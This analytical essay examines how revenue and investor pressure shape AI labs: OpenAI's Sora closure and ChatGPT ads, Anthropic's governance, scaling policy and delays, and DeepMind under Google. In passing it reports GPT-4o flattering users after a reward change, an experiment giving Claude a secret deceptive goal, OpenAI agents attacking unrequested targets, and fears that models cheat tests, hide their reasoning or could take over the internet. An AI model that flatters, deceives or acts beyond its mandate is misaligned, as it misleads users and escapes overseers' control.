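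Altman's explanation of the closure also went beyond finances. He compared it to OpenAI's decision to drop robotics and other projects that were going well so it could concentrate on GPT-3, an early language model, and said the coming models and agents were just as important. Coding models bring in revenue and speed up a lab's own research, so it is hard to tell whether revenue or research mattered more. Either way, the shortage of compute pushed OpenAI away from a media product.

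OpenAI had also considered keeping Sora going by putting it inside ChatGPT. Altman told the podcast host Laurie Segall that doing so "would have put a series of incentives on us" and led to decisions the company did not want to make, according to iHeartMedia. This is a fair description of the risk, since a company that runs a video feed has to compete with TikTok for people's time, though it was also a convenient thing for Altman to say after closing the app.

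### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once called the idea of advertising unsettling and said OpenAI would turn to it only as a last resort, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. In February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States.

Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* explains that the ads appear only to users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheap Go plan. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them apart from the answers, and says that advertisers can't influence what ChatGPT writes or read private conversations. By August, about 26 percent of responses came with an ad, according to a web analytics firm cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*.

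Revenue grew quickly. The figures below are annual rates, or what the business would earn in a year at its recent pace.

| When, in 2026 | Annual rate of advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| Late March | $0.1 billion |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion |
| 30 November, Cyber Monday | $3 billion |

The March figure comes from The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, the August one from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the last two from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure is the ad revenue from a single day of heavy shopping, scaled up to a full year. Friar, who announced it, said she did not want to oversell it.

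In April, OpenAI had told investors to expect more, forecasting advertising revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). If revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and then stayed at the Cyber Monday level through December, the total for 2026 would be a little under $1 billion. At the November rate, ads were bringing in about $0.5 billion a quarter, compared with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Advertising therefore does not yet pay for much of OpenAI's research.

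Advertising's appeal depends on the size of the audience. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $2 billion a year from advertising is less than $2 per person, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. But most users pay nothing, and OpenAI still has to run the model for them. At the same rate, a lab with 10 million free users would earn less than $20 million a year from advertising, which would hardly justify hiring a sales team.

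Investors do push OpenAI in this direction. In December 2026, Friar said that when she meets investors, they ask first about trust and then about how OpenAI will make money from its huge number of consumers, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*. This is probably the clearest case an outsider will find of investors pressing a lab over what kind of products it makes. But they would have no reason to ask this of a lab that had never built such an audience. Anthropic also depends on investors, yet it keeps Claude free of ads and mocked the idea of including them in its first Super Bowl campaign. Refusing is easier for Anthropic because it earns its money elsewhere.

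### A model that flattered its users

A company can end up with a product that panders to its users without anyone there deciding to make one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had begun to praise almost anything they wrote. OpenAI said it also encouraged anger and impulsive acts. The company started withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

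During post-training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Among other changes, this update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total, training favours the honest answer by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 60 percent, training favours the flattering answer by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

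OpenAI tested the update before release with automated tests and a trial with a small group of users, and both gave good results. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Afterwards it said that it would add such tests, let some users try new versions before release, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch even when test results looked good.

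A research-only lab would have no thumbs-up button and no trial users whose feedback could outweigh its testers' judgment. To that extent, the episode shows how having a popular product can change what a model learns, even when no investor asks for the change. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, largely because users complained, so the episode is poor evidence that the company wanted a flattering model to attract customers.

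### Companions and video feeds at xAI and Meta

Companies that did not depend on venture funds have made similar products. In July 2025 Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok. The best known is Ani, an anime character who flirts with users. Meta had been offering chatbots with invented personalities on its social networks since 2023, and in September 2025 it launched Vibes, its feed of AI videos, a week before Sora came out.

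Meta did not need any of this to pay for compute, because its advertising business already earned enough. xAI's case is less clear. It could draw on Musk's wealth and his other companies, but it was also raising money from outside investors and spending it fast, so it may well have wanted the subscription revenue.

Meta's existing business explains its choice better than a shortage of money does. Meta earns more when people spend longer on its apps, and it already has a large audience. Instagram has 3 billion monthly users, according to Sacra, compared with about 5 million for Sora. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* divides the users of such services into 1 percent who create, 9 percent who edit or share, and 90 percent who only watch. It places Sora with the 9 percent and Vibes with the 90 percent. By this reckoning, OpenAI had built an app for a small minority of users,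 whom it still had to attract.

Owning a platform also helps a company build the models. Sacra notes that the owners of large video platforms have videos to train on and records of what people watched, while OpenAI had to make deals with companies such as Disney. When OpenAI dropped Sora, its best video model ranked 19th on one public leaderboard. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* lists ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google among those well ahead of it. ByteDance created TikTok, Google owns YouTube, Kling belongs to another Chinese short-video company, and xAI shares an owner with the social network X.

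### The case for entertainment

Kommers and Holtzman (2026) make the fullest argument for the fifth premise in *AI as Entertainment*, published in January 2026, two months before Sora's closure. They predict that entertainment will become a primary source of income for the big AI companies and will shape the technology they build. They cite an estimate that suppliers had agreed to provide OpenAI with around $1 trillion of computing power over a decade. Tools for work might not earn that back, they argue, because AI had not yet transformed the economy, and companies would then have to look for revenue elsewhere.

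Kommers and Holtzman argue that entertainment is large enough to supply it. Their rough annual figures are $20 billion for music streaming, $85 billion for news, $90 billion for publishing, $115 billion for long videos, $190 billion for short ones and $450 billion for games and other interactive media, which total $950 billion. They also cite a forecast of $3.5 trillion for all media and entertainment by 2029.

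They also collect evidence that people already use AI for fun:

- In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 73 percent had used AI companions, and the most common reason was that they are entertaining.
- A quarter of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 said they used chatbots just for fun or escapism.
- In a five-week study in which people received a daily prompt to use an AI system, their motivation to use AI for practical purposes rose by about 20 percent and levelled off after the first week. Their motivation to use it for entertainment kept rising for longer and reached about 30 percent.
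- Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented or famous characters, had between 20 million and 28 million monthly users in August 2025.

All of this is evidence of use, and Sora's early popularity shows that use can be a poor guide to revenue. Children are among the keenest users and have the least money, so a company that wanted to profit from them would probably have to sell advertising. Social networks came to favour whatever kept people looking, because that made room for more ads. Kommers and Holtzman warn that AI companies could repeat the mistake unless someone finds a better measure of good entertainment than the time people spend on it.

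The earlier calculation based on Peterson's model implies that OpenAI and Anthropic would need about $1.1 trillion in combined annual revenue to justify their November 2026 valuations, even on the easier assumptions. That is more than the entire $950 billion entertainment market, which labs would have to share with Netflix, TikTok and everyone else in the business. Entertainment could be a good business for a lab and still fall far short of covering the cost of frontier development.

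### Selling to businesses

Kommers and Holtzman's prediction depends partly on whether tools for work disappoint, and so far they have not. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue without a video app or advertising, and PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's coding tool was part of the reason.

OpenAI has also shifted towards business customers. In March 2026 Friar said that about 60 percent of its revenue came from consumers and 40 percent from businesses, according to The Daily Upside. That month executives decided to cut back on what they called "side quests" and concentrate on businesses and programmers. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that by November Brockman was saying businesses supplied most of the revenue, and that total revenue had nearly tripled in a year.

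The premise is more plausible if it covers only chatbots. ChatGPT subscriptions brought in money quickly in 2023, when models could hold a conversation but could not reliably complete a long programming job. Consumers still supply a large part of OpenAI's revenue. As models improved, businesses began to pay for work that no chatbot had been able to do, and they became the quickest source of revenue. What a lab short of money will sell therefore depends a good deal on what its models can do at the time.

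Whether a lab goes into media seems to depend more on its audience and its owner than on how badly it needs money. Meta needed new income the least, but it built a video feed because it already had billions of viewers and sold advertising aimed at them. OpenAI, which had a vast free audience but no video platform, has kept advertising and dropped video. Anthropic had neither and has stayed out of both businesses. Even under heavy investor pressure for revenue, a new lab with no users and no social network would find it cheaper to sell to programmers than to gather an audience as large as Meta's or OpenAI's.

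## Anthropic: selling to businesses while promising to put safety first

Anthropic has stayed out of video apps and advertising, but it depends on investors as much as OpenAI does. It also promises to put safety ahead of profit. If investors and rivals force a lab to pursue only profit, Anthropic will likely break that promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

### Why a lab concerned with safety went into business

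Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Dario had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits that lab to developing powerful AI safely.

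The founders believed that a lab could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models itself. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment that shows why. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was planning a version of Claude with one goal its users knew about and a secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned him not to assume an answer, since a crude deception might vanish just because it was inefficient. Such an experiment needs a model that can sustain a deception and researchers who can retrain it.

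Anthropic sold shares to pay for such models. Its first round, in May 2021, raised $124.6 million, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). That is almost as much as OpenAI's nonprofit ever received in cash from donors. Another early funder was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. In 2024, FTX's administrators sold its stake of roughly 8 percent for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. By then, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

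*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason for going into business. Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would start to compete over safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Anthropic would have had this reason to seek customers even if a billionaire had covered its computing and all its other costs, because rivals have little reason to imitate a company without customers.

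The same essay casts some doubt on the founders' first reason. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Anthropic's early models were less useful for safety research than the founders had hoped, and mainly kept the company in business until better ones arrived. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight. A lab could therefore do a good deal of safety research on them without paying for the next generation, though it could not study dangers that appear only in later models.

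### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held Claude back to allow more time for safety tests and to avoid starting a race between AI companies. ChatGPT then won the large consumer audience that Anthropic might have had. In 2023 Anthropic offered the first Claude only to users it had approved, then opened the chatbot to the general public that July with Claude 2.

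The decision shows that a young lab with almost no revenue can refuse to launch a product. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic did not know how large a market it was giving up. Amodei later described the decision as a one-off.

### Businesses and programmers

Because ChatGPT was so far ahead among consumers, Anthropic had more to gain from selling to businesses. By November 2025 it had 32 percent of the business market for language models, the largest share of any company, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion in November.

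This market also suits a company with a reputation for caution. A bank that gives a model access to its records cares a lot about whether it follows instructions, so some of the work that makes Claude safer also makes it easier to sell.

Anthropic's researchers use the coding tools that the company sells. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Improving Claude's coding therefore pleases customers and helps Anthropic build the next Claude. OpenAI's work on Sora did much less to help it build its next models.

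So Anthropic has less reason than OpenAI to complain that products distract it from frontier research. But the overlap is a problem for anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly. The first reason Amodei gives for slowing down is that AI is getting better at building its successors, and coding tools, Anthropic's best-selling kind of product, contribute to that. A research-only lab would probably build coding tools for its own staff too, so commercial pressure is only part of the cause.

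### The public benefit corporation, the trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic has three safeguards against pressure from investors. The first is its legal status as a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) quotes the company's stated purpose, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law allows directors to put that purpose ahead of profit but does little to require it.

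The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to supply directors who will put safety first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and with no financial interest in the company. In 2023 Anthropic gave the trust a special class of stock with the power to elect and remove some directors. That number was to grow with time and fundraising, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

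Accounts of the trust differ partly because they date from different stages of this process. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the 2026 prospectus says the directors elected by the trust fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. NPR gives the current number as four of seven. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can choose directors who would.

The third safeguard is the founders' voting power. The prospectus sets out five classes of shares:

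| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | 49.9 percent of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
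| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |

Founder LLC holds a single share and decides by majority how to vote it. Any four founders can therefore choose the three directors whom the trust does not appoint, even if every other shareholder objects. Strategic partners that hold Class N shares have almost no formal say. Amazon and Google can still put pressure on Anthropic because they supply much of its compute and sell its models to their own customers.

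Accounts differ on how the trust can be dissolved. Fried and Reiter described a kill switch that a large enough majority of stockholders could use. NPR, reporting on the listing, says that dissolution requires the approval of all seven founders as well as a majority vote of shareholders. NPR's account is more recent and fits the founders' new role in the prospectus, so it probably describes the current rule, under which any one founder could block dissolution.

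However, if the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards the shareholder majority, all seven acting together could abolish the trust without anyone else's vote. Otherwise, they would need support from employees or investors. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees might join forces in this way if the trustees wanted to delay a model by a couple of months for extra tests.

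Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most founders have left and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* A hostile buyer would therefore need longer to replace the board. If the trust's stock disappears or passes to someone with other aims, Anthropic's rules will still require directors to respect the company's public purpose.

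These safeguards are strongest against outside shareholders and would be weaker if the founders themselves wanted to release a model too early. The trustees could then try to stop them through the board, but the founders would have a way to remove the trust.

In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, *Time* reported. Anthropic was trying to reassure both investors and the public about its trust. Investors wanted a board that would not suddenly throw the company into chaos, but the trust could protect people only if it could threaten unwelcome changes.

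### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of increasingly capable models. The first version committed the company to pausing development if it could no longer keep its models safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now sets safety goals in documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and grades its own progress.

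Kaplan, also the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy still allows for delaying dangerous AI, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios for the wording.

This condition could severely limit a delay. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest rival and considers any lead of two months or more significant. If Anthropic stops and the rival keeps going at the same speed, the condition allows a delay of about two months, but it allows none if the companies are level to begin with.

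A reasonable argument for the condition is that the world may be no safer if the most careful lab stops and a careless one overtakes it. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it proposed that leading labs agree on a way to slow down or pause together. It said that one lab pausing alone would achieve much less, according to Fudan University. But any lab can use this reasoning to justify carrying on, including those that others regard as careless.

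Kaplan also refers to competitors in his explanation and does not mention shareholders. A research-only lab would face the same problem if it felt it had to stay at the frontier. The policy change is therefore good evidence of pressure on release timing, but weaker evidence that investors caused that pressure.

In the same month, Anthropic was willing to lose an important customer. It had agreed in November 2024 to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, whose software helps armed forces find targets. But it would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks broke down in February 2026, and the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

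Hermle would have expected another company to step in. His argument also implies that the backers of an uncooperative lab will take their money elsewhere, but Anthropic's did not, and investors were still eager to buy its shares nine months later.

### Mythos and the other withheld models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. It gave access to selected partners instead. Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for such dangers, said that Mythos could find tens of thousands of software flaws that even the best human experts would struggle to find, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Mythos could also write the code to exploit them.

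Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The model was in the same class as Mythos but had safeguards to restrict dangerous work in hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic kept the original Mythos limited to partners.

Anthropic may well have lost revenue in those nine weeks, as it told investors in its prospectus. But it could bear the delay. OpenAI, its main rival, was finishing a similar model but planned to give it only to a small group of companies, so it was not about to take the market. Anthropic was also short of compute, and any chips it did not use to serve Mythos to the public could serve customers of its other models.

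In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said on 14 August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. By 1 September, OpenAI planned a wide release of Astra soon, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

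A delay of a few weeks over the risk of hacking is weak evidence that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust makes a difference. OpenAI has no such trust, yet it held back a model for much the same reason as Anthropic. A company with an ordinary structure would also hesitate to sell a tool that might break into its customers' computers.

Anthropic's August report also described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many of the company's internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to sell it, but its staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data. The company told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The decision not to sell it may therefore not be another case of restraint.

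Such a model can also speed up research before customers can use it. Keeping it from the public reduces the risk that criminals will misuse it, but does much less about the danger Amodei puts first, which is AI that helps build more powerful AI.

In June the Commerce Department also limited Anthropic's sales by ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic disputed the order, so it cannot take credit for restraint in that case.

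### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, a few days after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning. He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He was worried by AI's growing part in its own development and by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

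His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The second step might need government waivers, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

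In January Amodei thought slowing down was practically impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats the September essay as a change of direction and says no lab had previously promised to act without waiting for others. But he calls the measures modest. Having evaluators on site does not by itself slow development, although outsiders would find it hard to trust any promised delay without them.

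Amodei also wrote that coordination would let companies take their time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He evidently expects a company that slows down alone to lose some. Joe Benton, who had just left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies can either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk doing enormous harm themselves.

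### Going public

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, selling them at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion before fees. In the prospectus, it told buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit also reports a warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon business opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

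Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not prove that Anthropic will sacrifice profits. But they do make it harder for shareholders to claim later that Anthropic did not warn them it might.

Tallarita doubts that votes are the main way shareholders will affect the company. If Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, he told NPR, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press for a different decision. The people making these decisions own a lot of shares themselves. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion at the time of the listing. According to The Straits Times, they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

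NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity. If that excludes the founders, the average holding is about $44 million, and a 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce it by more than $4 million. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expects so much new wealth to inflate egos and raise the stakes inside the company. She also questions how its work with Palantir fits a mission to benefit humanity. But she thinks it has done a fairly good job of studying what its models can do and publishing the results.

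Stavros Gadinis, who directs a business law centre at Berkeley, told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed about delaying Mythos at a time when they thought they were "leading the pack". The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if they disagreed or Anthropic fell behind.

Amodei answered such doubts on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued that the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. He has a point, because a company with plenty of cash can wait longer for its next sale. But his promise goes much further than the scaling policy, which allows Anthropic to stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.

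### Employees' fears and a six-week delay

On 24 November, soon after the listing, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of the employees' worries, that training models to pass tests can teach them to cheat and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some employees thought their companies could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

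Several also feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The sources were anonymous, and their fears are not evidence that executives have put profit first. But Anthropic's employees own valuable shares, so those who want to halt training are arguing against their own financial interests. That makes their warnings more credible, and suggests that wealth has not silenced everyone in the way Kreps and Tallarita might fear.

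Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Its shares fell below $83 for the first time in premarket trading that day, but we can't tell from one morning's prices whether the article caused the fall.

A company can still earn money from a model it keeps in-house. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to offer the strongest models only through applications for business, science and mathematics, so customers would benefit from a model without being able to use all its abilities. This might satisfy investors, but researchers warned that using such a model inside the company has its own risks.

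On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving over 100 more. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

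This is better evidence of restraint than the Mythos decision because Anthropic delayed training as well as a release, acted after going public, and took people away from the teams that build new models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

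The financial cost is probably small. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 20 percent, and the delay postpones its release by the full six weeks. At the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue, Anthropic would lose about

17 × 0.2 × 6 ÷ 13 ≈ $1.6 billion.

That is 1.5 percent of what it had just raised from the listing and the accompanying private share sale. Existing products would keep selling in the meantime, and researchers could use the idle chips for other work.

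### A long delay while behind

Anthropic has shown that it will accept delays of weeks or months while it is leading or close to the lead. It has not yet had to decide whether to accept a year's delay while a rival is ahead and customers are leaving. The 2022 decision is not evidence of what it would do in that case, because Anthropic then had few customers to lose.

By a rough calculation, if Anthropic released nothing new for a year and lost 5 percent of its revenue each month to a rival with a better model, it would take in about $49 billion over the year, compared with $68 billion if sales held steady. The payments due on its compute contracts in the year from September 2026 come to almost $70 billion, so it would be about $20 billion short before paying its staff.

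Anthropic's cash could cover that several times over, and investors could not vote to end the delay. Paying for the rest of its contracts afterwards would be harder, because Anthropic would need hundreds of billions of dollars while its sales were falling and its share price was lower. Its employees might also start leaving for the company that had overtaken it.

The founders would have to decide whether to continue under those conditions. The scaling policy would no longer require them to wait, since they would have lost their lead. The trust could still use the directors it elects to insist on waiting, unless the founders used their power to dissolve the trust.

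## Google DeepMind and DeepSeek: labs paid for by another business

Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep convincing investors that their research will pay, while a lab that belongs to a profitable business has to convince only its owner. Google has paid for DeepMind's research out of its advertising profits since 2014, and Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek's with money from a Chinese hedge fund. For years neither lab needed customers to stay in business. But both now offer chatbots, and in 2026 DeepSeek started raising money from outside investors.

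### Google buys DeepMind

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to work towards AGI. Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Fortune reports that Hassabis chose Google over a higher offer from Meta.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts the choice that Larry Page, then head of Google, offered him. Hassabis could spend the prime of his career gathering resources on Google's scale, or use Google's and get on with the work. Hassabis resented the business side of running a company and found the choice easy. He accepted that his research needed a great deal of money, but hoped a rich owner would spare him from earning it.

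For several years Google covered DeepMind's losses. The lab's UK accounts show losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. That year's loss was less than 2 percent of Alphabet's profit. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, £44 million on revenue of £826 million, but the revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet could therefore decide how much profit DeepMind made, so the accounts are better evidence that Google was willing to fund the lab than that DeepMind was commercially successful.

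DeepMind's leaders did not want to depend on that patience forever. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy and had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since Google owned it outright and paid its bills. If the founders had resigned, they would have had to leave the models and the computers behind.

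### AlphaFold

DeepMind's best-known work from this period was AlphaFold, which was not tied to a product. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which largely determine what they do in the body. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

The final training run was cheap. Dubach (2026), in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, reports that AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 of Google's own chips for about 11 days. At the cloud price Dubach uses, $32 per chip-hour, that comes to

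128 × 11 × 24 × $32 ≈ $1.1 million.

The experiments before the final run must have cost more. If the final run was a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project used about $11 million of computing. A charity could raise that much, but Google also paid a large team's salaries for years and was willing to wait.

Google's machines mattered more once the model worked. DeepMind had planned to let scientists submit one protein at a time and email them the predicted shape. Dubach recounts how Hassabis did some arithmetic on his phone during a meeting and asked why they didn't just predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins, at about ten seconds each. That would take one chip 63 years, but 1,000 chips a little over three weeks. At the same cloud price the job would cost about $18 million, far more than the final training run. DeepMind put the results in a free public database,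 as Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* describes. A lab that rented its computers might have charged for them.

Alphabet later built a business on this research. In 2021 DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs, which looks for new drugs and has partnerships with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a rich owner can free a lab from pressure to sell, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models. Google was patient with research that was cheap by its standards and did not threaten its products. Training Gemini Ultra, Google's first flagship model of the ChatGPT era, cost an estimated $191 million, more than 170 times as much as training AlphaFold.

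### What ChatGPT changed

That patience ran out after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress" (The Verge Today, *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*).

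Hassabis has said that DeepMind already had systems roughly as good as ChatGPT but had chosen not to release them. In an August 2025 interview with the *Guardian*, which Dubach quotes, he said that given a free choice he would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold". He would have liked to approach the last stages of AGI in the manner of CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took a decade or two longer. He also sees benefits in the race, such as faster progress and public access to technology only months behind what the labs have. He may be idealizing a plan he never had to carry out, but few people were better placed to know what DeepMind would have done otherwise.

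Google could still easily pay for the old plan. Alphabet's annual profit rose from about $34 billion in 2019 to $132 billion in 2025. But its main business now had a serious rival. Google sells advertisements next to search results, so it loses money when people take their questions to ChatGPT. DeepMind employed many of the people who could build an alternative, and Google needed them to work on that instead of spending ten years on something else.

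Another explanation for part of the change is that language models turned out to be a much more direct route to general AI than DeepMind had expected. Hassabis had thought that one, two or three more breakthroughs might be necessary, but transformers and some reinforcement learning were enough. Without an owner to please, DeepMind might therefore have moved many of its researchers to language models anyway, but it would have had much less reason to hurry the models into a search engine. The threat to search explains the pressure on release timing and product type better than it explains the whole shift in research.

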